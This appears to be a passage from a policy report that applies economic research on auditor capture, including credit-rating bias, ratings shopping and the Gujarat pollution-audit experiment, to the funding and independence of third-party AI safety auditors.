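Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) explains how future fees threaten an auditor's independence. An auditor that already knows a client can do the next audit more cheaply than a new auditor could. Existing clients are therefore especially profitable, so the auditor has a reason to keep them happy.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 million a year in profit to its auditor for the next five years. At an interest rate of 10%, those profits are worth $3.8 million today. The auditor has found that a model is over the threshold, and will lose the client if it reports this. If it softens the report and is exposed, it will lose $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million if the chance of exposure is 10% and $8 million if it is 40%, so the auditor profits from softening the report only when the chance is below 19%.

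The auditor gains less by shading its report if the developer might stay after an honest one. If the developer would leave only half the time, the gain averages $1.9 million, and a 10% chance of exposure is barely enough to deter shading.

Most of the $20 million would come from losing other clients. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms therefore have more reason to report honestly on any one client, because they have more other business to lose. If all clients are worth the same and exposure would drive away all the others, the break-even chance of exposure is one divided by the number of other clients. An auditor with 100 other clients is honest if the chance of exposure is above 1%. With five other clients, the threshold is 20%, and with only one, shading the report is profitable unless exposure is certain.

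A developer hoping for an easy pass would leave a lenient auditor because the regulator had stopped accepting that auditor's reports, not because of the leniency itself. The prospect of losing clients therefore keeps an auditor honest only if the regulator is willing to reject the auditor's work.

### Why honesty may require high fees

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that weighs a bribe against its future income. In each period, a new firm arrives that knows the quality of its product. That quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The certifier charges a fee, p, for an honest test. Before testing, it can instead offer the firm a false certificate of top quality in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the product, and if the certificate was false, they never trust the certifier again.

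The certifier's choice comes down to four steps:

1. Only firms with a quality above 2p buy an honest certificate, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier disclosure models. The uncertified firms average p, so buyers pay p for their products.
2. A false certificate raises that price from p to 1, so an uncertified firm would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p.
3. If a test costs the certifier c, honest work earns it (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period on average. At an interest rate of r per period, its future profits are worth (1 − 2p)(p − c)/r.
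4. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much to it as the bribe.

The table shows the highest interest rate at which a certifier stays honest when testing costs nothing. A higher rate means the certifier cares less about the future.

| Fee | One certifier | Two certifiers sharing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.29 | 17.2% | 8.6% |

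A monopoly certifier earns the most at a fee of 0.25. Raising the fee slightly above that level reduces its income only a little and raises the price of uncertified products, which makes firms less willing to pay a bribe. Strausz concludes that keeping a certifier honest sometimes requires a higher fee than a monopolist would choose.

Splitting the market among several certifiers makes honesty harder to sustain, because each has less future business to lose. Strausz finds that certification therefore tends towards monopoly. If one developer a year needs a certificate and the interest rate is 10%, a lone certifier charging 0.25 stays honest, but two sharing the work do not. If ten developers a year need certificates, the interest rate per developer is only about 1%, and certifiers are honest in every case in the table. Competition brings out more information in Lizzeri's model, where certifiers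 cannot lie, but it can also weaken their reasons for telling the truth when they can lie.

The model leaves out one weakness of a monopoly auditor. If only one organisation can test whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator that catches that organisation slanting a report may have to keep using it. An auditor that knows this has less reason to fear being caught.

The model also assumes that buyers always find out the truth. If they find out only some of the time, the certifier compares the bribe with its future profits multiplied by the chance of exposure. At a fee of 0.25 and an interest rate of 10%, the future profits are worth 1.25 and the bribe 0.75, so the certifier refuses the bribe only if the chance of exposure is at least 60%.

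Capture can also mean that the auditor doesn't do the work. Strausz cites a German laboratory whose 40,000 dubious tests for BSE, a fatal cattle disease, forced the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002. Observers mainly blamed the laboratory's attempt to cut costs, and the meat producers had known that its procedures were sloppy. An AI auditor could likewise save money by cutting short its search for dangerous skills, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

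### Three chances to pass

Suppose each auditor wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. If the developer of an unsafe model hires three auditors and shows the regulator only the best report, it has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting at least one pass. With five auditors, the chance is 67%. These figures assume that the auditors' mistakes are independent. The developer gains less if the auditors all use the same tasks and methods.

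A pass is much weaker evidence of safety when developers can hire several auditors and hide the unfavourable reports. Suppose 30 of 100 models are safe, and auditors always pass the safe ones. If each developer hires one auditor, 44 models pass, and a model with a pass is 68% likely to be safe. If each developer can try up to three auditors and show only a favourable report, about 64 models pass, and that likelihood falls to 47%. Hiring several auditors improves the evidence if the regulator sees every report. If it saw all three and required three passes, fewer than one unsafe model would get through on average.

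Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) examines how bond issuers shop for credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay. According to the summary of their result in Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), more complex assets lead to more shopping and to a systematic bias in the ratings that investors see. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so shopping gains the issuer little. They disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages, so the best of several ratings is further from the average.

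AI evaluations resemble the complicated bundle. Three honest auditors might test a model that solves 52% of dangerous tasks in the long run. If their scores differ only because each auditor draws its own 400 tasks, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the lowest of the three averages 49.9%. If the auditors also use different tools and prompt the model differently, the standard error might be five points. The lowest score would then average 47.8%, more than two points below the 50% threshold.

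*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a market in which agencies can inflate ratings and issuers can shop for favorable ones. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee but risks its reputation. According to Becker and Milbourn, the model predicts that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, and that competition makes the problem worse.

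Competition can make a rating agency more likely to inflate ratings. In a simplified example, an issuer would pay $10 million for an inflated rating if all investors were trusting, and proportionally less if only some were. Inflating the rating would lose the agency an expected $4 million in future business, so it does so only when more than 40% of investors are trusting. If a competitor takes half of the agency's future business, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the threshold falls to 20%. Competition also lets the issuer go to another agency if the first refuses. A regulator that must approve any model that passes a test, but cannot check the test, is in the same position as a trusting investor.

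A firm can shop for a favourable auditor only if it can stop unfavourable results from appearing. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest rating agencies, rate almost all corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. The agencies cannot rate mortgage bundles and similar products in this way, because they depend on the issuer for information. An AI auditor can usually test a model on public sale without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

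### Other services and borderline answers

An auditor that loses a client may lose more profit from other work than from the audit. If the developer in the first example also bought consulting that earned the auditor $3 million a year in profit, the relationship would be worth $15.2 million to the auditor instead of $3.8 million. With the same $20 million loss from exposure, shading the report would be profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 76%.

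The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. According to Strausz, Andersen allegedly received other lucrative contracts in return for favourable audits. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then required American firms to separate accounting from consulting. Strausz objects that this could make capture worse, because it removes some of the future income that an auditor would lose by being dishonest.

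Whether he is right depends on which clients buy the consulting. If each of an auditor's six clients bought $3 million of consulting, and the other five would leave after an exposure, the loss would also quadruple, to about $76 million. The break-even chance of exposure would be 20%, the same as without consulting. Other services are most dangerous when one audited client buys far more of them than the others do. This is a reason to ask how much Accenture earns from its separate business with Anthropic, and how that compares with its income from other AI developers.

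Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that auditors' bias is often unconscious, rather than the deliberate decision modeled in calculations like these. In their account, it builds up gradually as auditors who want to keep a client come to find its explanations convincing.

AI tests leave room for this kind of bias because someone has to decide whether a partly successful answer counts. Suppose a model clearly solves 188 of the 400 tasks and gives borderline answers to another 30. An auditor that accepts half of the borderline answers reports 203 successes, or 50.8%. One that accepts a third reports 198, or 49.5%, which puts the model under the threshold. Either auditor could sincerely defend its marking. The threat of a penalty will have less effect on an auditor that does not think it is doing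 anything wrong. Having the answers marked by someone who does not know whose model produced them may help.

### When S&P started charging issuers

Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

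Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, estimated the effect of payment by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general change in the bond market is unlikely to explain the rise.

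The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a typical bond, relative to a safe one, by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

After 1974, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or with weaker credit, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern points to a conflict of interest rather than a correction of ratings that had been too strict. The comparison is the cleanest evidence from the ratings industry that payment matters, but it covers only one agency's switch to charging issuers half a century ago and cannot show whether the bias was deliberate or unconscious.

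Long relationships also seem to favour the rated firm. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for firms with more incentive to manipulate the information they supplied or pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest. These results fit the repeat-business model, but they could also arise if agencies were honest and their long-standing clients had learned what information to show them.

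### What happened when Fitch arrived

If payment by issuers biases ratings, more competition between agencies might reduce or increase that bias. Fitch, a smaller rival of S&P and Moody's, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings in industries where competition had increased a lot with their ratings in industries where it had increased less.

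They found three signs of decline as Fitch's share grew. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, their ratings matched bond prices less closely, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. (Low and high here mean the 25th and 75th percentiles of Fitch's share.)

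Becker and Milbourn checked several other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or making more profit, and financial ratios from firms' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. Ratings shopping could not easily explain the results, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly every bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

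In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the finding, arguing that unobserved differences between industries had distorted the comparison. After controlling for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. It is therefore unsettled whether competition inflated corporate ratings.

Competition has also improved some ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market previously served by one agency. Other research found benefits from competition among analysts who recommend shares. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong, while a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years.

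Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, argued in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise good ratings. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. The head of a dominant agency has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the remark about investors is a useful warning that those who rely on a rating may also want it to be generous.

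Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an upgrade lets them earn a higher return without holding the extra capital. Making the users of a report pay for it therefore does not remove bias if they also benefit from a favourable result. A bank that wants to use a powerful AI model but needs a safety certificate first would be in a similar position to these investors.

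### Factory inspections and warnings of bankruptcy

Factory inspections are closer to AI audits than bond ratings are, because the inspector visits the firm and looks for specific violations. Many brands set codes of conduct on working conditions for their suppliers and hire outside auditors to check compliance. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

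The buyer wants to know about violations that could embarrass it, and the supplier wants to keep its orders, so the result fits the repeat-business model. But the payment system was not randomly assigned, so suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better conditions or have had more time to prepare.

Payment was only one of several influences on the reports. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, when they had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. Returning auditors may have recorded fewer violations because they had grown too friendly with the supplier, or because the supplier had fixed the problems found earlier. Inexperienced auditors could produce a lenient report even if the buyer paid for the audit.

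Accounting provides some of the best evidence that auditors can resist pressure from clients who pay them. When an auditor doubts that a company will survive the coming year, it is supposed to say so in a "going-concern" opinion. Companies dislike these warnings because they frighten lenders and investors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied financially distressed American companies to see whether auditors were less willing to issue warnings to clients that paid them more. They found no significant link between the warnings and either audit fees or fees for other services, and argued that the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from pleasing a client.

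This result is compatible with the evidence on S&P. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, investors have an obvious reason to question the auditor and perhaps sue. In the repeat-business example, this corresponds to a high chance of exposure and a large loss. The accounting result also concerns the size of the fees, whereas Jiang and colleagues studied who pays them. American companies all pay their own auditors, so comparing clients with large and small fees would miss a bias that affected all audits equally.

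### The case for letting the seller pay

Payment by sellers can bias certificates, but it also has an advantage that may help explain why buyers have accepted it for so long. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that when sellers can buy certificates, a buyer learns something even from a seller who does not have one. If the buyer has to order the test instead, the buyer learns nothing about the product from the absence of a test.

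For example, suppose that 40 of every 100 products are good. A good product is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 5.5 to make, while a bad one is worth 2 and costs nothing. Testing is free for the certifier, which sets its own fee. Without certification, buyers would pay at most the average value, 5.2, so nobody would make good products at a cost of 5.5.

If sellers pay, the certifier charges 4.5. All the sellers of good products buy a certificate and the others do not, so the buyer always knows whether a product is good.

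If buyers pay, the certifier charges 2. Sellers of good products ask a price of 6, and so do two thirds of the sellers of bad ones, hoping to avoid a test. Half of the products priced at 6 are therefore bad. Buyers test two thirds of these products and catch about 27 bad ones, but they buy another 13 bad ones untested at 6. The certifier also earns less, about 107 per 100 products instead of 180.

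A certifier paid by buyers chooses a fee that leaves them as unsure as possible, since they are then most willing to pay for a test. Stahl and Strausz point out that this problem can disappear if donations or public subsidies let the certifier charge less than its costs. Buyer payment may then be the better system. Their example is nonprofit consumer organisations that sell test results to readers.

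Their argument has two limits that matter for AI. It assumes that certifiers are honest, so it shows only what a regulator might lose by abandoning seller payment, not whether this loss would exceed the gain from reducing capture. It also covers only voluntary certification. If the law requires every developer to have an audit, the regulator learns nothing from a developer's decision to buy one, and the main advantage of seller payment disappears.

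Sellers also pay because, once one investor has a rating, others can copy it for free. Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that agencies began charging issuers around the time photocopying became cheap. AI safety reports have the same problem, because everyone benefits from a public warning but few people have a reason to pay for it. A public body could pay instead, but a regulator without a budget for audits may have to choose between an audit that the developer pays for and no audit.

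Changing who pays would not stop a firm from misleading the auditor. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, used to get test products directly from manufacturers. After catching a manufacturer manipulating the products, it began buying them from shops, according to Stahl and Strausz. An AI developer could similarly mislead an auditor by supplying a special version of a model for testing.

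### Making a bribe worth less

The certifier can also make bribes less tempting by changing what it reports. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, show that deliberately imprecise certificates can help keep the certifier honest. In Lizzeri's explanation, by contrast, the certifier issues vague certificates only to increase its income.

Suppose half of all products are good and worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. A certifier that issues fully accurate certificates charges 0.5, and only firms with good products pay, so it earns an average of 0.25 per product. A firm with a bad product would pay a bribe of up to 1 for a false certificate. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least 1, which requires an interest rate of 25% or less per period.

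Now suppose the certifier gives its top certificate to only two thirds of the good products, chosen at random. All other products, including every bad one, get a lower certificate. One in four products with the lower certificate is good, so buyers pay 0.25 for each. The certifier can charge every firm 0.25 and earn the same income as before.

A firm with a bad product would still pay up to 1 for the top certificate, but a certifier that took this bribe would lose the 0.25 the firm would have paid for an honest test. The certifier would therefore gain only 0.75 from the bribe, so it stays honest at interest rates of up to 33%. Firms have as much reason as before to make good products, since a good product still earns 0.5 more on average than a bad one.

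This is a second argument for coarse public certificates, besides the earlier one that they attract more applicants. But they have a serious drawback in a safety test, because a third of the safe models would not receive the top certificate, and their developers would face unnecessary delays or extra safeguards. Like Strausz, Pollrich and Wagner assume that buyers eventually learn the truth. If nobody ever checks, the certifier has no future profits at risk, and imprecise certificates do not help.

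### Few clients and few checks

AI auditing has few of the conditions that encourage a paid auditor to be honest. An auditor working for six developers of equal size has only five other clients to lose, so by the earlier calculation it gains from slanting a report in a client's favor whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. The auditors that DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied worked in a much larger market, where losing one client mattered less.

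An auditor that shades its reports probably has a low chance of being caught. A developer's model may have a dangerous skill that no user ever exploits, and the regulator usually cannot repeat the test. Even if someone did, a single wrong result would prove little, because an honest auditor using 400 tasks has about a 20% chance of scoring a model below 50% when its true rate is 52%. Three such errors in a row would be suspicious, since an honest auditor would make them less than 1% of the time. But an auditor that tests only a few models a year could shade its reports for a long time before anyone saw a pattern.

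Auditors' profits are also small compared with what a release can be worth to a developer. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year for a basic audit and keeps a fifth as profit. Five years of that profit are worth about $380,000 today at an interest rate of 10%. A developer facing a delay that would cost it $50 million could offer far more than that without paying an obvious bribe, for example by hinting at a contract for a larger audit. Price competition would reduce the auditor's future profits further.

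Other features of the field discourage biased reports. Many evaluators work for nonprofits and chose the job because they worry about AI risks, whereas the models of capture include only financial motives. The field is also small, so an evaluator known to have shaded a report might struggle to find another job. Some clients may want strict audits because they need to find weaknesses before attackers do. How much these motives offset the financial ones is unknown.

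Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR takes no money for its risk assessments but still depends on developers for access to their models. The value of future access would replace the $3.8 million in the repeat-business calculation. An auditor may also depend on a developer's money in ways unrelated to its conclusions, as Epoch AI did when its contract for FrontierMath restricted who could see the problems.

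Legal liability might make up for the low chance of exposure, but its effect depends on who is liable. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston model organisations that must buy a certificate before anyone will believe their statements. When these organisations need the certificate whatever it costs, making certifiers more liable for mistakes reduces the trust that outsiders can place in the certificate. Making the organisation liable for false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust. Compulsory AI audits would create this kind of demand, so the model supports penalising developers that mislead auditors or regulators, rather than relying on penalties for auditors alone.

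The evidence that payment biases reports comes from other industries. Dave and colleagues simulated a paid evaluator, but only with invented firms. METR and AVERI took no payment, so their reports provide no evidence of its effect. Measuring that effect would require independent tests of models that paid auditors had already assessed, much as researchers checked pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

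## Changing who appoints and pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues took the choice of auditor away from about half the factories in a pollution-control scheme in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors then reported far more violations and that the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. They knew of no other market in which the audited firm did not hire its own auditor, so their experiment is the closest available test of the reforms that people now propose for AI.

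### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years running. The board could decertify an auditor for filing false reports.

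Audit prices suggested that the rules were not working. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and both factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Measuring the pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the scheme, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

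The experiment covered the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers split a provisional list of 633 plants at random, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both halves. That left 233 plants under a new system and 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
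- **Fixed pay.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, typically about ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew the odds. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

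Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had no warning, and the board never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

### More violations reported, less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but only 41% met it in the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have bunched in that band too.

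The new system changed the reports a great deal. Across all pollutants, the estimates of Duflo and colleagues imply the following:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check readings over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings over the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the back-checks' | 35% | 86% |

The gap between the first two rows, which measures false reports of compliance, fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, a drop of 81%. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

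In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

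The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, perhaps because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board closed plants, cut off their utilities or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. An AI developer whose model solves 52% of dangerous tasks would also have little to fear from an honest report if the regulator acted only on scores of 80% or higher.

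Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and an incomplete estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced assignment, fixed pay and back-checks together, because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each change contributed.

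The effect may not divide into a fixed share for each change, because the changes depend on one another and each might do little alone but a lot in combination. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with a fixed fee and some back-checks. If the regulator assigned auditors but let the fee fall to 24,000 rupees, the auditors could not afford to take the readings. If the fee rose without any checks, an auditor could keep the extra money, or hand it back to the plant, and go on inventing numbers.

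The timing of the bonus partly separates its effect from that of the other reforms. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start of 2009, when there was no bonus and nobody had specified a penalty for inaccuracy. Their readings then drifted down during the year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, the readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped even after the other reforms were in place.

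The evidence on the bonus is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not choose at random who was eligible. That winter, they also showed each auditor how accurate its first-year readings had been, to explain the bonus formula, and the board received a summary of the auditors' accuracy. Auditors might have improved because they learned that their errors were visible, rather than because of the money.

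Duflo and colleagues also report what they call tentative evidence that the risk of a check matters by itself. After the colleges began surprise back-checks under the old system, auditors whose readings had recently been checked there became more accurate at old-system plants. Checks made no such difference under the new system, where auditors already expected them.

The same project also tested a different remedy, sending more government inspectors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a policy report on the project, gives preliminary results. Recently retired board staff raised inspections from about two a year to about four at a random half of the plants. Those plants received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers attribute the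 small effect to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty. The estimate is too imprecise, though, to show that inspections work less well than reformed audits.

Several features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce in AI. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, the scheme had 34 to 42 audit firms to draw on, and the board could shut a factory down. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

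### Where AI auditors get their money

According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess frontier AI generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The mix varies widely between auditors, and so does the funding each has to worry about losing.

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its funding commitments of about $71 million make it somewhat less dependent on any one donor. The money would last about four years if each of its roughly 35 staff cost $500,000 a year.

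But METR depends instead on donors and on access to AI companies' models. Donors who are alarmed by AI may prefer worrying results, while those who have invested in it may prefer reassuring ones. The Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, relied on access to four companies' internal models, and donors could not replace that access if a company withdrew it.

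AVERI, which took part in the double-blind test of Gemini, has a slightly different funding rule. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the institute launched that January on the idea that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, accepts computing credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

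Computing credits threaten an auditor's independence less than cash does because they can't be used to pay salaries, and getting them from six donors is safer than relying on one. Still, METR used about $400,000 of free computing in its Hugging Face investigation, roughly the cost of a whole audit at the lowest assurance level. An auditor that lost its credits would have to raise that sum elsewhere or run fewer tests.

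Other nonprofits do take developers' money. FAR.AI, which tests how well AI safeguards resist attack, charges for its services so that its charitable funds do not subsidise private companies. This is a good reason, and it applies to METR too, since METR's donors are paying for work that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford. FAR.AI gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies, and its page *We are committed to transparency* promises strict safeguards for its independence. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with companies such as Google and with the British government.

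The repeat-business model applies most directly to commercial evaluators such as EquiStamp, Scale AI and Accenture, because they depend on clients for business. Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI lasts only a few months, so Apollo has reason to want OpenAI to hire it again, whatever the fee.

State institutes are funded by governments, so they don't need donors or clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources. The institutes' budgets depend on ministers and legislators, who may also want the country's AI companies to do well. Where the law gives the institutes no right to test an unreleased model, they need the developer's permission, just as METR does.

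A ban on payments to the organisation also does not remove the conflicts of interest of staff who hold shares in AI companies or hope to work for them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees of these companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time.

### Five ways to arrange selection and payment

The proposals for AI auditing differ in who holds four powers: choosing the auditor, paying it, ending its work and checking its reports.

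| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Auditor and developer, by agreement | Donors | The developer, by withdrawing access; donors, by withdrawing money | Usually nobody |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's administrator | Developers jointly | The administrator; developers too, if they can leave the fund | The administrator |
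| Pay but not select | A regulator or other outside body | The audited developer, at a fixed fee | The body that made the appointment | The same body |
| State auditor | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers or the legislature | The legislature and the courts |
| Auditor of auditors | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer; the supervisor, by removing approval | The supervisor |

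When philanthropy funds an audit, the developer no longer pays the auditor but can still choose and dismiss it. The amount of funding also depends on donors' interest rather than on how many models need testing. Koivula and Tlaie credit philanthropy with filling the gap so far but consider it too unpredictable to support a whole field.

They propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to meet eligibility rules and rotate between companies after a set period. They could also report attempted interference through a protected channel, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions. The proposal is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection system,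 which began when more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865.

With six contributors, such a fund would have between $60 million and $300 million a year, which is a lot in a field where a moderately thorough audit might cost a little over $1 million. But a voluntary fund could depend heavily on its largest contributor. If one company paid $50 million and five others paid $10 million each, that company, which would also be the one spending most on AI, could halve the fund's budget by leaving. Preventing this would require a compulsory levy.

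Pooling also leaves the industry with a common interest in lenient auditors. No assessor would lose income by offending one company, but the fund's administrator might lose income by offending all of them. Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That might be the quickest way to start, but it would give the companies a say in who chooses their auditors.

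"Pay but not select" is a simpler arrangement, in which the developer pays the auditor but someone else appoints it. According to MINT Lab, AVERI's Miles Brundage raised it in August 2026, alongside pooled funding, as one way to finance auditing on a large scale. It needs a fee that does not depend on the outcome and a rule that the developer cannot delay or reduce payment because it dislikes the report. The evidence from Gujarat is encouraging but indirect, because a central pool rather than the plants paid the auditors there.

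Developers would object to handing their secrets to an auditor they had not vetted, and would probably ask for a right of refusal. Even a limited right would make a lenient audit more likely. Suppose five auditors are qualified and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses freely will always get the lenient one, while random assignment gives it a 20% chance. If the developer can reject one assigned auditor and draw again from the rest, its chance rises to 40%, and with two rejections it reaches 60%. A regulator could instead require the developer to show a specific conflict of interest or security risk, and let someone else rule on the objection.

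Assignment also works poorly when there are few auditors to assign. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, a developer knows nearly as much about its next auditor as if it had chosen the auditor itself. Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of work, as it does in financial auditing.

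With a state auditor, the AI developer neither chooses nor pays its auditor. But a state auditor can have trouble hiring staff and can be subject to political pressure, and the Gujarat inspections show that public inspections change little if violations are rarely penalized.

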